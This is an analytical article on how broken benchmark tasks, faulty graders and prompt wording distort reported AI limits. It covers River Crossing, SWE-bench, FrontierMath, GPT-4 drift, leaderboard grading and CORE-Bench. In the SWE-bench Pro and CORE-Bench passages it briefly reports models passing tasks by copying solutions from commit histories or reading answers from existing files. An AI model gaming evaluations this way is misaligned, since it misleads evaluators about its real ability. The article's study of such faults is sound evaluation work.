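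Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the pattern differently, comparing it to the narrow band of unusually hard cases in many combinatorial problems, with easier cases on either side. They place puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three beyond this band, describing them as easier and having more solutions, but by their own rule these puzzles have no solutions. When their test went from five pairs to six, the boat also went from three seats to four, so the drop in difficulty came from the extra seat and doesn't show how larger groups affect the puzzle.

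Their main conclusion, that Apple's River Crossing failures "hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations", is also too strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other models Apple tested failed at three pairs, which was solvable from the start. The later success at three pairs came from using a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That difference is a finding about Gemini, and it counts against any claim that reasoning models in general can't solve River Crossing. But it doesn't show that Apple's test was unfair to the models it tested. Finding that out would require running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 on the solvable puzzles, including the ones with a boat for four. If Claude solved 100 pairs and still failed at three pairs, the obstacle would be the difficulty of finding a solution, not the length of writing it out.

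### Did the wording of the rule mislead the models?

The prompt from Shojaee and colleagues words the puzzle's rule clumsily. It puts an aside about the boat before the exception for an actor whose own agent is there, then adds a remark about agents losing clients to rivals. In the appendix transcript where Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails with only two pairs, the model writes early on that the constraint is unclear. This suggests that the failures may have happened simply because the model misunderstood the rule.

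The rest of the transcript doesn't support that explanation. The model immediately and correctly restates the rule that the first actor cannot be with the second agent unless the first agent is there too. It then wrongly rejects two legal positions, one of which the prompt's worked example reaches after two crossings.

A few lines later, it accepts the other position, in which only the first actor has crossed, and then makes its illegal crossing. (Apple's annotation marks this error but gives the wrong bank.) Sending the two agents across together would have been correct.

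The model's judgements contradict each other, which looks more like careless checking than a misreading of the rule. If it had misread the rule, it would have judged the same position the same way each time. For example, if it had taken the rule to ban any contact between an actor and another actor's agent, it would have had to reject the starting position, where all four people stand on one bank. But this is one abridged transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often the other failures had the same cause.

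In the retest, Gemini solved the small puzzles with nearly the same prompt, which is further evidence that the wording was not a serious barrier. But a stronger model may understand a clumsy sentence better, so the wording could still have hindered Claude. A direct control would be to give Claude the same three-pair puzzle with a clearer rule, such as "wherever there is an agent, every actor present must have their own agent with them".

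This control should not use the familiar story of husbands and wives, because Claude might solve that version by remembering a published answer rather than by understanding the rule better. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. That may be true of the version with actors and agents, but Efimova notes that researchers have used the couples puzzle and its close relative, with missionaries and cannibals, to illustrate methods in artificial intelligence since the early 1960s. If the control used the clearer rule with unfamiliar characters, an improvement would be much harder to attribute to memory.

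## How often are benchmark tasks themselves broken?

Audits from 2026 found faults in at least a sixth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% of those in SWE-bench Pro, both programming benchmarks, and in 42% of those in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A short program can expose the impossible River Crossing puzzles, but an expert can need hours to find a fault in a programming task or an advanced mathematics problem, and until someone finds it, people attribute the failure to the model.

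### How broken tasks cap the score

If even correct solutions fail on a share b of a benchmark's tasks, a perfect model scores 1 − b. As models improve, their scores approach that figure without passing it, so a chart of the scores flattens at a false ceiling that looks like a limit on the models' ability.

Broken tasks distort the scores of good models most. If a fraction b of the tasks are broken and a model passes none of them, a score of s means that it solves s/(1 − b) of the sound tasks. When 20% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 8% solves 10% of the sound ones. A model that scores 76% solves 95% of them, so its failure rate on the sound tasks is 5%, not 24%. Broken tasks therefore matter most when scores are high and have stopped rising, which is also when people begin to ask what the models can't do.

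### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code as it was before the maintainers resolved that issue. It must then change the code, and its change is graded with hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while the others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

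The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from the maintainers' fix, so they may check for details that aren't in the issue. OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on the cleaned set then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

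Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks they examined (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One of the 49 tasks was to improve a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The maintainers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by name, so a correct solution that uses any other name makes the tests crash. One of the 26 concerned a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The maintainers fixed three separate issues in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one, so models often failed even when they had fixed that issue correctly.

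If no model can pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score is 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, is close to that. The faulty tasks would account for 82 of that model's roughly 96 failures, and it would have passed about 97% of the sound tasks.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks that o3 often failed. The broken tasks among them make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks, which is a minimum because the engineers did not review the other 362.

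### How a model can pass an impossible test

The ceiling of 83.6% holds only if models always fail the faulty tasks, but OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This probably came from Django's public release notes, which were in its training data.

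OpenAI then tested for this sort of memory more widely. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could know only from having seen the task before. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. GPT-5 could see the real solutions and might have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the examples it published by hand.

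Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a model's score on the same benchmark. A test that requires a name the task never states lowers the score of a model that solves the problem afresh, but a model that remembers the name passes. If a model scored 80.9% and passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, its success rate on the sound tasks would be about 89%, compared with 97% if it had passed none of the faulty ones. The score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, and a later model could score above 84% by remembering more, without being a better programmer.

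In a survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecaster expected a top score of 88% by the end of the year, about seven points too high. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, looked for an explanation in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It doubted that flawed tasks had capped scores near 80%, because other analyses estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. It suggested that models might still fall short on some problems, or that the gap between forecast and result might be due to chance.

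OpenAI's count shows that the assumed error rate was too low, but Epoch AI had a second argument that holds up better. Across all its runs, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. That leaves about 65 unsolved, so if 82 tasks are faulty, models must have passed at least 17 of the faulty ones. The faults limited a model with no inside knowledge to about 84%, but a model with such knowledge could score higher.

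### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, had made the same switch on its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* called the change "a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities".

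In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken.

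A broken task can fail a good solution because its tests are too strict, or because its prompt leaves out requirements that the tests enforce or points toward the wrong behaviour. It can also pass an incomplete solution because its tests check too little. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

Tasks whose tests check too little don't lower the ceiling on scores, so subtracting the full 30% from 100% would put it too low. Excluding them leaves about 170 tasks whose flaws put the model at a disadvantage by the agents' count, and 180 by the engineers' count, for a ceiling of 75% to 77%. But the best models had reached 80.3%. To score that high, even a model that solved every other task would have had to pass at least 26 of these flawed tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

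A model could have passed a broken task by remembering the original fix, guessing an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or looking up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

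The reviewers may also have called too many tasks broken. The engineers first judged each task from its description, its tests and the reference solution, whereas the agents could explore the project's files and run its code. A required name that the description doesn't state may seem impossible to guess until one sees how the project names everything else. OpenAI thinks instead that the agents undercounted broken tasks. That seems likely for tests that check too little, but for strict tests the agents had better evidence.

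*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the online forum LessWrong, reached a similar figure. It checked the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required class names "verbatim as implemented". The highest achievable score would then be between 76% and 85%. The audit is one person's judgement, but it covers the tasks that OpenAI's filter did not flag as well as those it did.

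The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so these faults did not look like a limit of the models. The danger was that people would take the whole rise as progress in programming.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. Models can run Python code, and a program checks their final answers.

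When the benchmark appeared, 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved less than 2% of it. eWeek reported that AI systems were "hitting walls" on advanced mathematics, and PC Gamer's *A new math benchmark just dropped* quoted Epoch AI's own conclusion that there was a "substantial gap" between AI and mathematicians. That conclusion was right about those models, because even if 43% of the problems had been impossible to pass, a score of 2% would mean solving only about 3.5% of the rest.

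Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) made a more careful argument, based on a plateau in the share of problems solved. The researchers ran GPT-5 32 times on the private problems in Tiers 1–3 and counted the problems it solved at least once. The share was 29% after one run, 35% after two, and 46% after 32. Each doubling of the runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before, so they estimated that the share would level off below 50%. They also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

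Adding all their runs of every other model brought the total solved to 57%, or 165 of 290 problems. They guessed that more runs of all these models would bring it to 70% at most, leaving 30% unsolved. They allowed 10% for errors in the benchmark, which they considered a cautious figure, and concluded that about 20% were "likely out of reach for current models".

The 10% figure was far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected benchmark came out on 12 June, after a human review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems (43%) were corrected or removed.

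Errors in 43% of the problems could account for the whole 30% that the researchers expected to stay unsolved, and the hundred extra attempts couldn't have revealed this. Some sound problems may still have been too hard for the models of October 2025, and models may have passed some faulty ones, since an error in the wording doesn't always change the answer. But a problem's never having been solved was now much weaker evidence that models couldn't solve it. To its credit, the October post limited its conclusion to the models of the time and called part of its estimate guesswork.

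### How the FrontierMath scores moved

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version are "higher across the board" but that the models rank similarly. We would expect this if most of the errors had lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version. Part of the large gap between it and Fable 5 comes from the corrections. If GPT-5.4 Pro passed none of the faulty problems, it solved about 87% of the sound ones on Tiers 1–3 and about 61% on Tier 4. These are upper limits, since every faulty problem it did pass would lower them. Fable 5's lead on Tier 4 would remain large even if GPT-5.4 Pro's score there were 61%.

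Some scores may also have been too high, because OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI keeps the rest private and compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two sets. The model solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of those it could not. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign that access inflated the scores, but with only 48 private problems in Tier 4, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

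Epoch AI had already made small corrections in January 2026, when it found two faulty problems in Tier 4, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In one, the grader had rejected correct answers from five OpenAI models or settings. The other had an error in the question, and two of the models that tried the corrected version solved it. Each problem in the 48-problem set is worth about two percentage points. Faults in the evaluator's connection to the model can also distort scores. For one preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of 290 problems still failed with technical errors after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. This capped that model's score at 93% but did not affect any other model's.

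### Which items an audit checks

An audit that looks only at failed tasks misses the faults that let wrong solutions pass. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, of which ten reject every solution and ten accept anything. A model that can solve 70% of working tasks would solve 56 of the 80 that work and pass the ten that accept anything, for a score of 66%. If an audit of its failures removed the ten impossible tasks, the score would rise to 66 out of 90, or 73%. This is too high because the ten tasks that accept anything are still in the benchmark.

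OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified tasks it reviewed from those that o3 often failed. This was sensible for explaining a plateau, but it can't give a corrected score for the benchmark. For SWE-bench Pro, the filter also used the tests and the models' attempts across the set, which helps explain how OpenAI could find tests that check too little. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got no closer review.

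A random sample avoids this bias but depends on reviewers noticing the errors. Before the 2026 audit, Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random subsample of FrontierMath a second time. They found errors in about one problem in 20, which Epoch AI compared to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. The 2026 audit found eight times as many. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so reviewers who don't redo the whole solution can easily miss a faulty step.

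Errors also matter in much easier tests, where models score near the top. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. The best models of the time still failed some simple tasks on the cleaned versions, including elementary-school math word problems. Vendrow and colleagues found that wrong labels had been hiding real failures like these, since a model's last few errors are easy to blame on a benchmark known to contain wrong answers.

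## When does the grader mark a right answer wrong?

A grader mostly marks a right answer wrong when its program cannot parse the form the answer comes in. Even when the question and answer key are sound and the model has solved the problem, a line break or a fraction written as a decimal can get the answer marked wrong. An impossible task lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but a grader that fails on one style of writing lowers the scores of only the models that write that way, so it can also change which model looks best.

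### How a grader turns a reply into a mark

A grader has to find the answer in the reply, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at each step. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a popular ranking of open models that included a test of 1,324 hard mathematics problems.

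The prompt showed the model five solved examples, and the model had to end its reply the same way, with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct". The grader looked for that phrase, so if a model wrote "Therefore, the sum of the infinite geometric series is 7/9", the grader found no answer and marked the reply wrong.

When the grader found an answer, it passed the text to an algebra program, which couldn't read "100%", an interval or a matrix. The program read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. The grader also failed to match 1/3 with 0.333333, or "k = 1" with "1".

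For code, the grader runs the program against a set of tests, so one stray character can make a correct solution fail. For prose answers, evaluators often ask a second language model whether the reply agrees with the answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, reports that changing only how the grader finds the answer in a reply can shift scores on the MATH competition problems by up to ten points.

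### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's chat models at the time. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that checks solutions, the share of its replies that were accepted fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had declined, and the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* (Confino, 2023) reported the first result as a fall from 98% to 2%.

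The programming score fell because of formatting. The prompt asked for only the code, but the June version added marks before and after it that tell a chat window to display the text as code, and LeetCode cannot run a submission that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the evaluation had penalized the newer model for trying to be more helpful, and that Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code was correct. The second objection isn't quite right, because LeetCode does test each submission. But a reply with the extra marks failed whether or not its code was correct, so the 10% score doesn't show how much of the code was correct.

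In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code and submitted it again:

| Model version | Accepted as sent | Accepted after removing the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

With this change, GPT-4's 42-point fall became an 18-point rise. That is nine more problems solved out of 50, which could be partly luck, but the results no longer show the reported decline in programming.

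The prime-number result came from the choice of test numbers, not from a grading error. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way, which explains why its score on the original test had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. They concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" at the task and that only the usual guess had changed. Even when a model wrote out its working, it typically listed the possible divisors and then gave a verdict without dividing by any of them.

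Chen and colleagues' revision used 1,000 numbers, both prime and composite, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is what guessing would produce, but the March score is too high for a model that calls everything prime. The composites in this test may differ from those used by Narayanan and Kapoor, who left out every number with a factor below 30. About 19 in 20 composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor. If the revised test included these numbers, the March version could have recognised many of them as composite, though the June version showed no such ability.

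The criticism also did not refute the finding that GPT-4 had changed how it responded to instructions. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step working, the June version usually gave only an answer to the prime question, and its average reply fell from 821 characters to about four. Chen and colleagues saw the effect more clearly when they asked the models to count "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Asking for working raised GPT-4's score from 27.0% to 83.6% in March, but only from 32.0% to 35.2% in June.

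Narayanan and Kapoor would call this a change in behaviour, not capability, because developers keep adjusting how a finished model responds without repeating the expensive training that gave it its abilities. In a talk that October, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same abilities. That is plausible, but neither their critique nor the revised paper reports a prompt that restored the June version's score on happy numbers.

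Some of the revised paper's evidence on following instructions also has a grading problem. When Chen and colleagues asked for "yes or no" in square brackets, the share of replies that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. They report that the June version did put its answer in brackets but capitalised the first letter. Better evidence comes from the instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", which GPT-4 followed on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June.

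A strict format can also make a model appear to improve. On a test that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The software around the model could read replies only in a particular format, and in Chen and colleagues' example, the March version had found the right answer but the software could not read it.

### Two repairs of a leaderboard

In 2023 Hugging Face added DROP to its leaderboard. In this test, a model reads a passage and answers a question that requires steps such as counting or sorting. The score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the answer key. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* (2023) reports that the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests.

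The grader converted numbers to a standard form, so that a key of 10 became 10.0, but it missed any number followed by a line break. A model that wrote "10" and then started a new paragraph got no credit. The harness also stopped every reply at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 down to 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. The same rule lowered the scores of good models that copied the format of the prompt's examples. After answering, they went on to write another question until they reached a full stop, and the extra words reduced their overlap with the key.

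Hugging Face cut the existing replies at the first line break and scored them again. The new scores, which it published only as charts, closely followed the models' results on other tests. But rescoring could not restore the missing decimals, and a proper repair required running more than half of the examples again. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken the equivalent of eight years on a single graphics processor, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. A similar rule ended replies to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at the first colon. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledges that this unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models.

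The new leaderboard that followed included the mathematics test. In the forum thread *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM Leaderboard 2?*, a user called invalid-access asked in July 2024 why Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's larger models, scored only 2.72 on the test. Seven months later Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with a new tool, Math-Verify, which fixes the failures described above. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems.

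Individual models differed widely from that average. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek's models usually put the final answer in a box, a common convention in typeset mathematics, and the old grader couldn't extract it. Their old scores therefore mostly reflected how they laid out their answers rather than how good they were at mathematics. Some models rose by nearly 90 points on the algebra problems, and many moved up 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

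Math-Verify also makes mistakes. One row in Hugging Face's own table of repairs shows the tool extracting 4 from a reply whose answer is 41, though this may be a typing error. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based graders, including Hugging Face's, and found that they still marked some correct replies wrong. The problem is worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers from many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a grader built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them. Gemini may have wrongly accepted some of the answers, but probably not three quarters of them.

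### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. In late 2025 the benchmark's team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95% on the hardest version, up from 42% a week earlier. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and had noticed errors in the grading.

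The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives the percentages, from which one can work out the number of tasks:

| Harness | Marking | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent (the team's own) | automatic | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | automatic | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | checked by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

With the new harness, 16 more tasks passed, and regrading added another seven, so about two thirds of the 53-point rise came from the harness and the rest from regrading. The team says it marked eight tasks correct by hand, so one of them had presumably passed already. It also removed a task because its dataset was no longer online.

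The grader was too strict because the team accepted only answers within a statistical interval around the results of three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so a tiny difference in a late decimal place counted as an error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The best agents scored about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and few got far enough to expose these problems. Opus 4.5 later scored 78%, and of the ten failures the grader recorded, seven were right answers, one was an impossible task, and only two were the model's mistakes.

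The regrading effect is well established because the team marked the same replies twice. The harness effect is less certain because the team did not report regrading the CORE-Agent run, which may have lost points for the same reasons. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later repaired the benchmark and tested both harnesses again. On the new set of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 passed 32 with CORE-Agent (82.1%) and 35 with Claude Code (89.7%), a gap of under eight points, down from 36.

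Grading did not necessarily cause the rest of the original gap. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original tasks, but even with credit for all 15, the first CORE-Agent run would have reached only 34 of 45, or 76%. They also replaced many tasks and ran the model with its reasoning switched on in Claude Code but off in CORE-Agent. The size of the harness effect therefore remains unclear.

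### Leaving out replies in the wrong format

Apple's researchers dropped badly formatted replies from their puzzle study, which can bias a result if the dropped replies differ from the rest. Suppose a model makes 25 attempts and produces ten correct lists of moves, five wrong lists and ten replies in prose. Dropping the prose replies leaves 15 and gives a score of 67%. The model's real success rate would be 40% if it gave up in all ten prose replies, and 80% if it described a correct solution in all ten.

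The filter's effect on Apple's results was probably small where it can be estimated. If the filter removed three of DeepSeek-R1's 25 attempts at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, as the score of 18.2% suggests, the true success rate was between 16% and 28%. At larger sizes, the filter can't have turned a correct list into a failure, so it could have produced the scores of zero only if the dropped replies included correct solutions.

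But it treats similar behaviour differently. A reply that offers only a program instead of 1,023 moves is dropped from the results, while one that adds a guessed list, as Claude's did in Chan's rerun, counts as a failure. Comparing two models at that size therefore requires knowing how many of each model's replies were dropped and roughly what they contained.

### Graders that accept wrong answers

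A more lenient grader will reject fewer right answers, but it may accept more wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared two graders on 500 MATH problems. The rule-based grader rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. One answer it rejected was 0.028672, which exactly equals the key's 448/15625. The language-model grader rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a reply that had miscopied the sum it was supposed to compute. The rule-based grader therefore made the tested model's score 10.4 points too low, and the language-model grader made it 17.4 points too high.

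Rules can be lenient too. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rule that accepts an answer off by one whenever the answer key is 10,000 or more, probably because it allows a small percentage of error. TauBench, a customer service test, counted empty replies as successes, according to the CORE-Bench team. In CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the right answer from a file already in the project, without reproducing anything. A grader that checks only the answer can't detect this.

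### Measuring a grader

Evaluators can measure both kinds of error by checking a sample of marks by hand. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports such a check of 100 mathematics judgements from each of three models. Google's Gemma 2 27B had a false-acceptance rate of 15% and never rejected a right answer. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong answer but had a false-rejection rate of 10%. All the errors concerned units, and a line in the grader's instructions might well have fixed them. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of error separately, since graders with similar overall accuracy can make opposite kinds of error.

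Another method is to test the grader on answers whose marks are known in advance. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) used 473 such answers, including exact answers, answers in different notation, whole numbers off by one and empty replies. The grader, a language model, made three mistakes, all on empty replies. Every evaluator could run this easy check, but it only covers variations that someone thought of. For example, the CORE-Bench team hadn't anticipated that agents would solve some tasks by another route.

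Published error rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of about 226,000 replies that a rule-based grader had marked wrong were right. Some had been rejected for a missing space or for writing ∞ where the answer key had +∞. That 38.5% is a share of rejected replies, while the 10.4% from the 500 MATH problems is a share of all replies. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based graders in mathematics accept 86% to 93% of right answers on average, so they reject 7% to 14%. In general science they accept only 35% to 58%.

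The share of rejected replies that are right is the most useful grader error rate for judging a claimed limit, and the easiest to measure, because it requires only reading a random sample of the rejected replies. Suppose a model scores 60% and a reader finds that 10 of 50 sampled rejections were right. Then the grader wrongly rejected about a fifth of the 40% it marked as failures, and the score should be about 68%. With so small a sample, the plausible range is 64% to 73%. The reader should also check some accepted replies.

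A language model can speed up the review of benchmark questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, with their answer keys and several replies to each, and asked it to flag invalid questions and grading faults. Human experts reviewed its judgements and found that 98% of the questions it flagged were invalid.

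When a model scores zero, reading even a few of its answers helps show how often the grader rejected right ones. If a reader checks 20 randomly chosen failures and finds no right answers, the grader is unlikely to have wrongly rejected more than about 14% of all the failures. Papers that report a collapse could state this figure next to the score.

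## How much of a reported limit comes from the wording of the question?

Wording accounts for nearly all of some reported limits and very little of others. Adding one sentence raised a model's score on a recall test from 27% to 98%, but eight solved examples did not help two small models that made mistakes when school math problems included irrelevant details. A rewording can also do part of the task for the model, which makes the higher score as misleading as the lower one.

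A clarification should meet two conditions. The evaluator could write it without knowing the answer to the item, and the model must still do the work the test measures. If a test asks when a train will arrive, "use the 24-hour clock" meets both conditions. "Remember to carry the hour" gives the model a step of the arithmetic, so it counts as help in a test of arithmetic, although it would be harmless in a test of reading timetables.

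### Giving models what people had received

In the nested sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the two nouns in between. An earlier comparison found that people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received training for the task. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, reran it with a few examples in the prompt, which was much less material than the people's training, and large models did better than the people had. Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

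The examples showed the models what the task was and did not contain the answers to the test sentences. They may also have served as practice, but the people had practised too. A comparison is fair if both sides get instructions or if neither does. Only the first is practical with people, because someone shown a sentence fragment without instructions won't know what to do with it.

### Asking for a judgement or measuring a preference

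Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias toward "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They compared the probabilities that models assign to the two sentences in a minimal pair, which differ only in the feature under test.

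According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions in the same sentences. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. People are near chance there too. The gap between the two probabilities also strongly predicted how people judged the sentences.

Both results can be true if the model is biased toward "yes". Suppose that half the sentences in a test are grammatical, and a model accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Its accuracy is only 65%, even though it clearly distinguishes the two groups. In a minimal pair the bias cancels out, because it affects both sentences in the same way.

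The minimal pair doesn't give away the answer, but it does make the question easier, because exactly one of the two sentences is wrong and the model doesn't have to decide where "odd" becomes "ungrammatical". Hu and colleagues' method is better for finding out whether a model has learned the grammar. Using the model as a proofreader requires explicit judgements, so the result from Dentella and colleagues remains relevant for that purpose, at least for models of that period.

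One could also object that people gave judgements while researchers read probabilities off the models. Asking both in the same format avoids this. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) tested ChatGPT on 148 constructions by having it rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale, and pick the better of two. They compared its answers with those of linguists and laypeople, and attributed their results partly to the nature of the judgement tasks.

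### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 could match people at letter-string analogies, the simplest of which have the form "a b c d becomes a b c e, so what does i j k l become?" In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 had seen many such problems in training, so they shuffled the alphabet and sometimes used steps of two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a similar test. Performance dropped in both studies, and both pairs of researchers concluded that the models' earlier success depended on problems that resembled their training data.

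One of the shuffled alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "z t n j" becomes "z t n r", because w follows k and r follows j. With steps of two, k would change to b and j to q.

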